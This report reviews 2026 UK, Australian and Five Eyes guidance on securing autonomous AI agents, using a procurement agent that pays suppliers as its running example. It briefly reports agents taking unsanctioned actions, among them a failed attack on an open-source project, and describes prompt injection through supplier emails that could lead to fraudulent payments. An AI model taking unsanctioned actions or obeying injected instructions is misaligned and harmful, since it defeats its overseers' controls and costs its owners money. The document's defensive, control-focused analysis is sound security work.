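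On 20 August, after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions, the centre added interim advice for organisations that give agents substantial autonomy. The incidents included the 19 instances in the July safety assessment. The most serious of these, according to CIR Magazine, was a failed attack on an open-source software project. Mascellino reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

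Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, then to write down what it may do and which "red lines" it must not cross. For the procurement agent, one red line would be changing a supplier's bank details.

The UK centre is clearer than the joint guidance that writing down a red line doesn't enforce it. It says "do not rely on prompting alone" and tells organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls. It also warns that when a conversation grows too long during a long task, the harness may compress the earlier parts, and an important constraint can disappear. The centre suggests repeating critical instructions. That helps the model, but a limit in the payment service is safer because it sits outside the model's context, where compression can't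 remove it.

The centre also ranks some measures by strength. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network and a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing equipment runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. An owner can use these scales to identify which level a system has reached and what the next improvement would be. The procurement agent can't reach the top network level, because it has to receive email and pay through a bank. Its owner can still deny all other connections by default, as the centre advises.

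Where the possible harm exceeds what an organisation will tolerate, the centre suggests additional safeguards, such as classifiers and "deterministic provers", presumably software that proves an action satisfies a rule. The advice again puts a soft measure (classifiers) beside a hard one (provers).

The centre also makes some suggestions that are easy to adopt and don't appear in the joint guidance. An organisation can at first run its agents only during office hours, when someone is there to intervene, and extend the hours once the controls have worked. It can also help outsiders identify its agents, for example by adding identifying information to their messages. A supplier who received strange emails from the procurement agent would then know whom to call.

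The closest equivalent to a policy decision point in Turner's account is a proxy that asks a person to approve communication outside agreed boundaries. Such a proxy can stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but it wouldn't stop a $4,800 payment to a fraudster, because the request would go to the company's own bank.

### Australia's advice on harnesses

ASD has also begun to treat the harness as a separate security subject, and has since released guidance on how it affects security, governance and operational risk. ASD uses the term broadly to include planning, output checks and coordination between agents as well as tool use. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness. The headline is more definite than David C at the UK centre, who wrote that injection may never be fully mitigated, but both views lead to the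 same design.

ASD's documents use "harness" in two senses. The first is the harness that runs the agent. The second appears in the November guidance on test environments, where an "AI testing harness" is the set of controls, monitoring and infrastructure used to manage a test, including containing and observing the agent. A buyer who asks a vendor for "harness controls" should therefore specify which software will enforce them.

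### New controls in the Australian manual

ASD's more exact recommendations are in its *Information Security Manual*, a catalogue of numbered security controls. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the June 2026 edition treated AI as a system to protect, a participant in software development and a tool for defenders. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds seven controls written for agents and amends an existing one on human approval:

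| Control | Recommendation | What it would mean for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2113 (amended) | Require human approval before sensitive or high-impact actions | A manager approves large payments |
| ISM-2133 | Give each agent a unique identity | It doesn't share an account with the travel agent |
| ISM-2134 | Keep a register of agents and verify it regularly | The company knows that the agent exists |
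| ISM-2135 | Record each agent's owner, purpose, identities, credentials, tools and data access | The entry names its owner in finance and lists its payment function |
| ISM-2156 | Allow only the tools, functions and permissions the agent needs | It has no shell |
| ISM-2157 | Limit each tool to what both the user and the agent's task permit | A clerk with a $1,000 limit can't use it to pay more |
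| ISM-2158 | Treat external content as untrusted throughout processing | An account number from an email stays untrusted after a model extracts it |
| ISM-2159 | Log tool calls, external requests and outputs centrally | An investigator can trace a payment |

The old version of ISM-2113 recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for approval, with each organisation defining which actions were risky. The new version is firmer because it recommends that they require approval for actions that are "sensitive or high-impact", but it no longer states who decides what counts as sensitive. An assessor could class every payment as sensitive, and the manager would then have to approve even the smallest invoice. To avoid that, the owner should write down a definition, and the reasons for it, before an assessor asks.

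ISM-2157 is the manual's version of the intersection used for delegated authority. It is more specific than the joint guidance's advice on least privilege, and an engineer could write a test for it.

ISM-2158 comes closest to the provenance labels of CaMeL and FIDES. ASD recommends that external content remain untrusted even after the software has checked and cleaned it, and that it be unable to modify or override system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or approval requirements. A company can enforce most of these restrictions by keeping the policies and permissions where the agent can't write to them. It can't fully enforce the restriction on overriding system instructions, because a model may still follow instructions in an email instead.

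Another new ASD control, ISM-2126, addresses the supplier fraud directly. It recommends that staff confirm who is making a request before they change bank details or carry out a financial transaction, using a method agreed in advance or a separate trusted channel, such as a telephone number already on file. A clerk who followed it would call the paper supplier before acting on the email. The control refers to "personnel", so a company that replaced the clerk with an agent could lose the check while still complying with the wording. The procurement agent's owner should still have a person make the call whenever a supplier's details change.

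ASD also replaced "users" with "human users" in 37 controls. ASD doesn't explain the change, but one effect is to separate rules for people from rules for software. An owner who relied on one of those controls to cover an agent should check whether it still does.

The September changes contain neither a central decision point nor explicit control flows. One new control, ISM-2136, recommends enforcing access decisions that take risk and context into account. It covers access to systems in general and does not specify which component should make the decisions.

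### Which controls are recommended and which are binding

The table compares the guidance by control. The UK row follows Turner's account, and the manual's row covers only the September changes.

| Guidance | Decision point for each action | Explicit control flow | Constraints agents cannot override | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for high-impact actions |
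| ASD statement, July 2026 | Absent | Recommended, as limits on planning | Recommended in general terms | Recommended for high-impact actions |
| UK interim advice, August 2026 | Absent | Absent | Recommended, through sandboxes and technical controls | Recommended for higher-risk uses |
| Australian manual, September 2026 | Partly: authorisation for each tool, without a central service | Absent | Recommended against override by external content | Recommended for sensitive or high-impact actions |

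None of these documents makes a control mandatory by itself. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that its material is general and not legal advice. ASD describes every new control in the manual as a recommendation. The advice becomes binding only if a law, a government framework or a contract adopts it.

Australian government bodies are the clearest case of organisations that could be required to follow these recommendations. The Department of Home Affairs sets minimum security standards through its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which the entities it covers must implement. *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* explains that the department's secretary can also issue directions that the heads of those entities must obey. In February 2026, one such direction required entities to list certain Cisco networking systems, update them and report possible compromises. A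 direction on agents could likewise make a recommendation such as ISM-2157 mandatory.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first new mandatory requirement in Australia's policy on government use of AI, and December 2026 for the rest. The DTA supplies an impact assessment tool to help government bodies identify and manage the risks of each use. An assessment may persuade a government body to add a policy decision point, but it doesn't enforce any limits itself.

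Separate Australian guidance for government agencies is more specific about agents. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, it advises agencies to use human oversight, auditable records of decisions, orchestration layers and ways to roll a system back. It defines agents as systems that act within "defined permissions and constraints", but the definition doesn't say how to enforce them.

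AI developers may face new legal duties before the companies that use agents do. The rapid review recommends that the Australian Government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This would help other organisations learn of failures sooner, but it wouldn't require any of the three controls.

For most private companies, the quickest way to make a rule binding is to write it into the purchase contract. The UK centre refers organisations to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, for good practice in AI security. A buyer could require a vendor to meet it, and a regulator could require the same of a whole sector. A buyer could also cite the joint guidance, but a clause that only repeats the phrase "declarative safety contracts" would let the vendor decide what it means. It would be better for the procurement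 agent's owner to require that the payment service refuse any payment above $5,000 without a matching approval. The owner could also require the vendor to demonstrate this refusal before delivery, once with the policy decision point running and once with it switched off.
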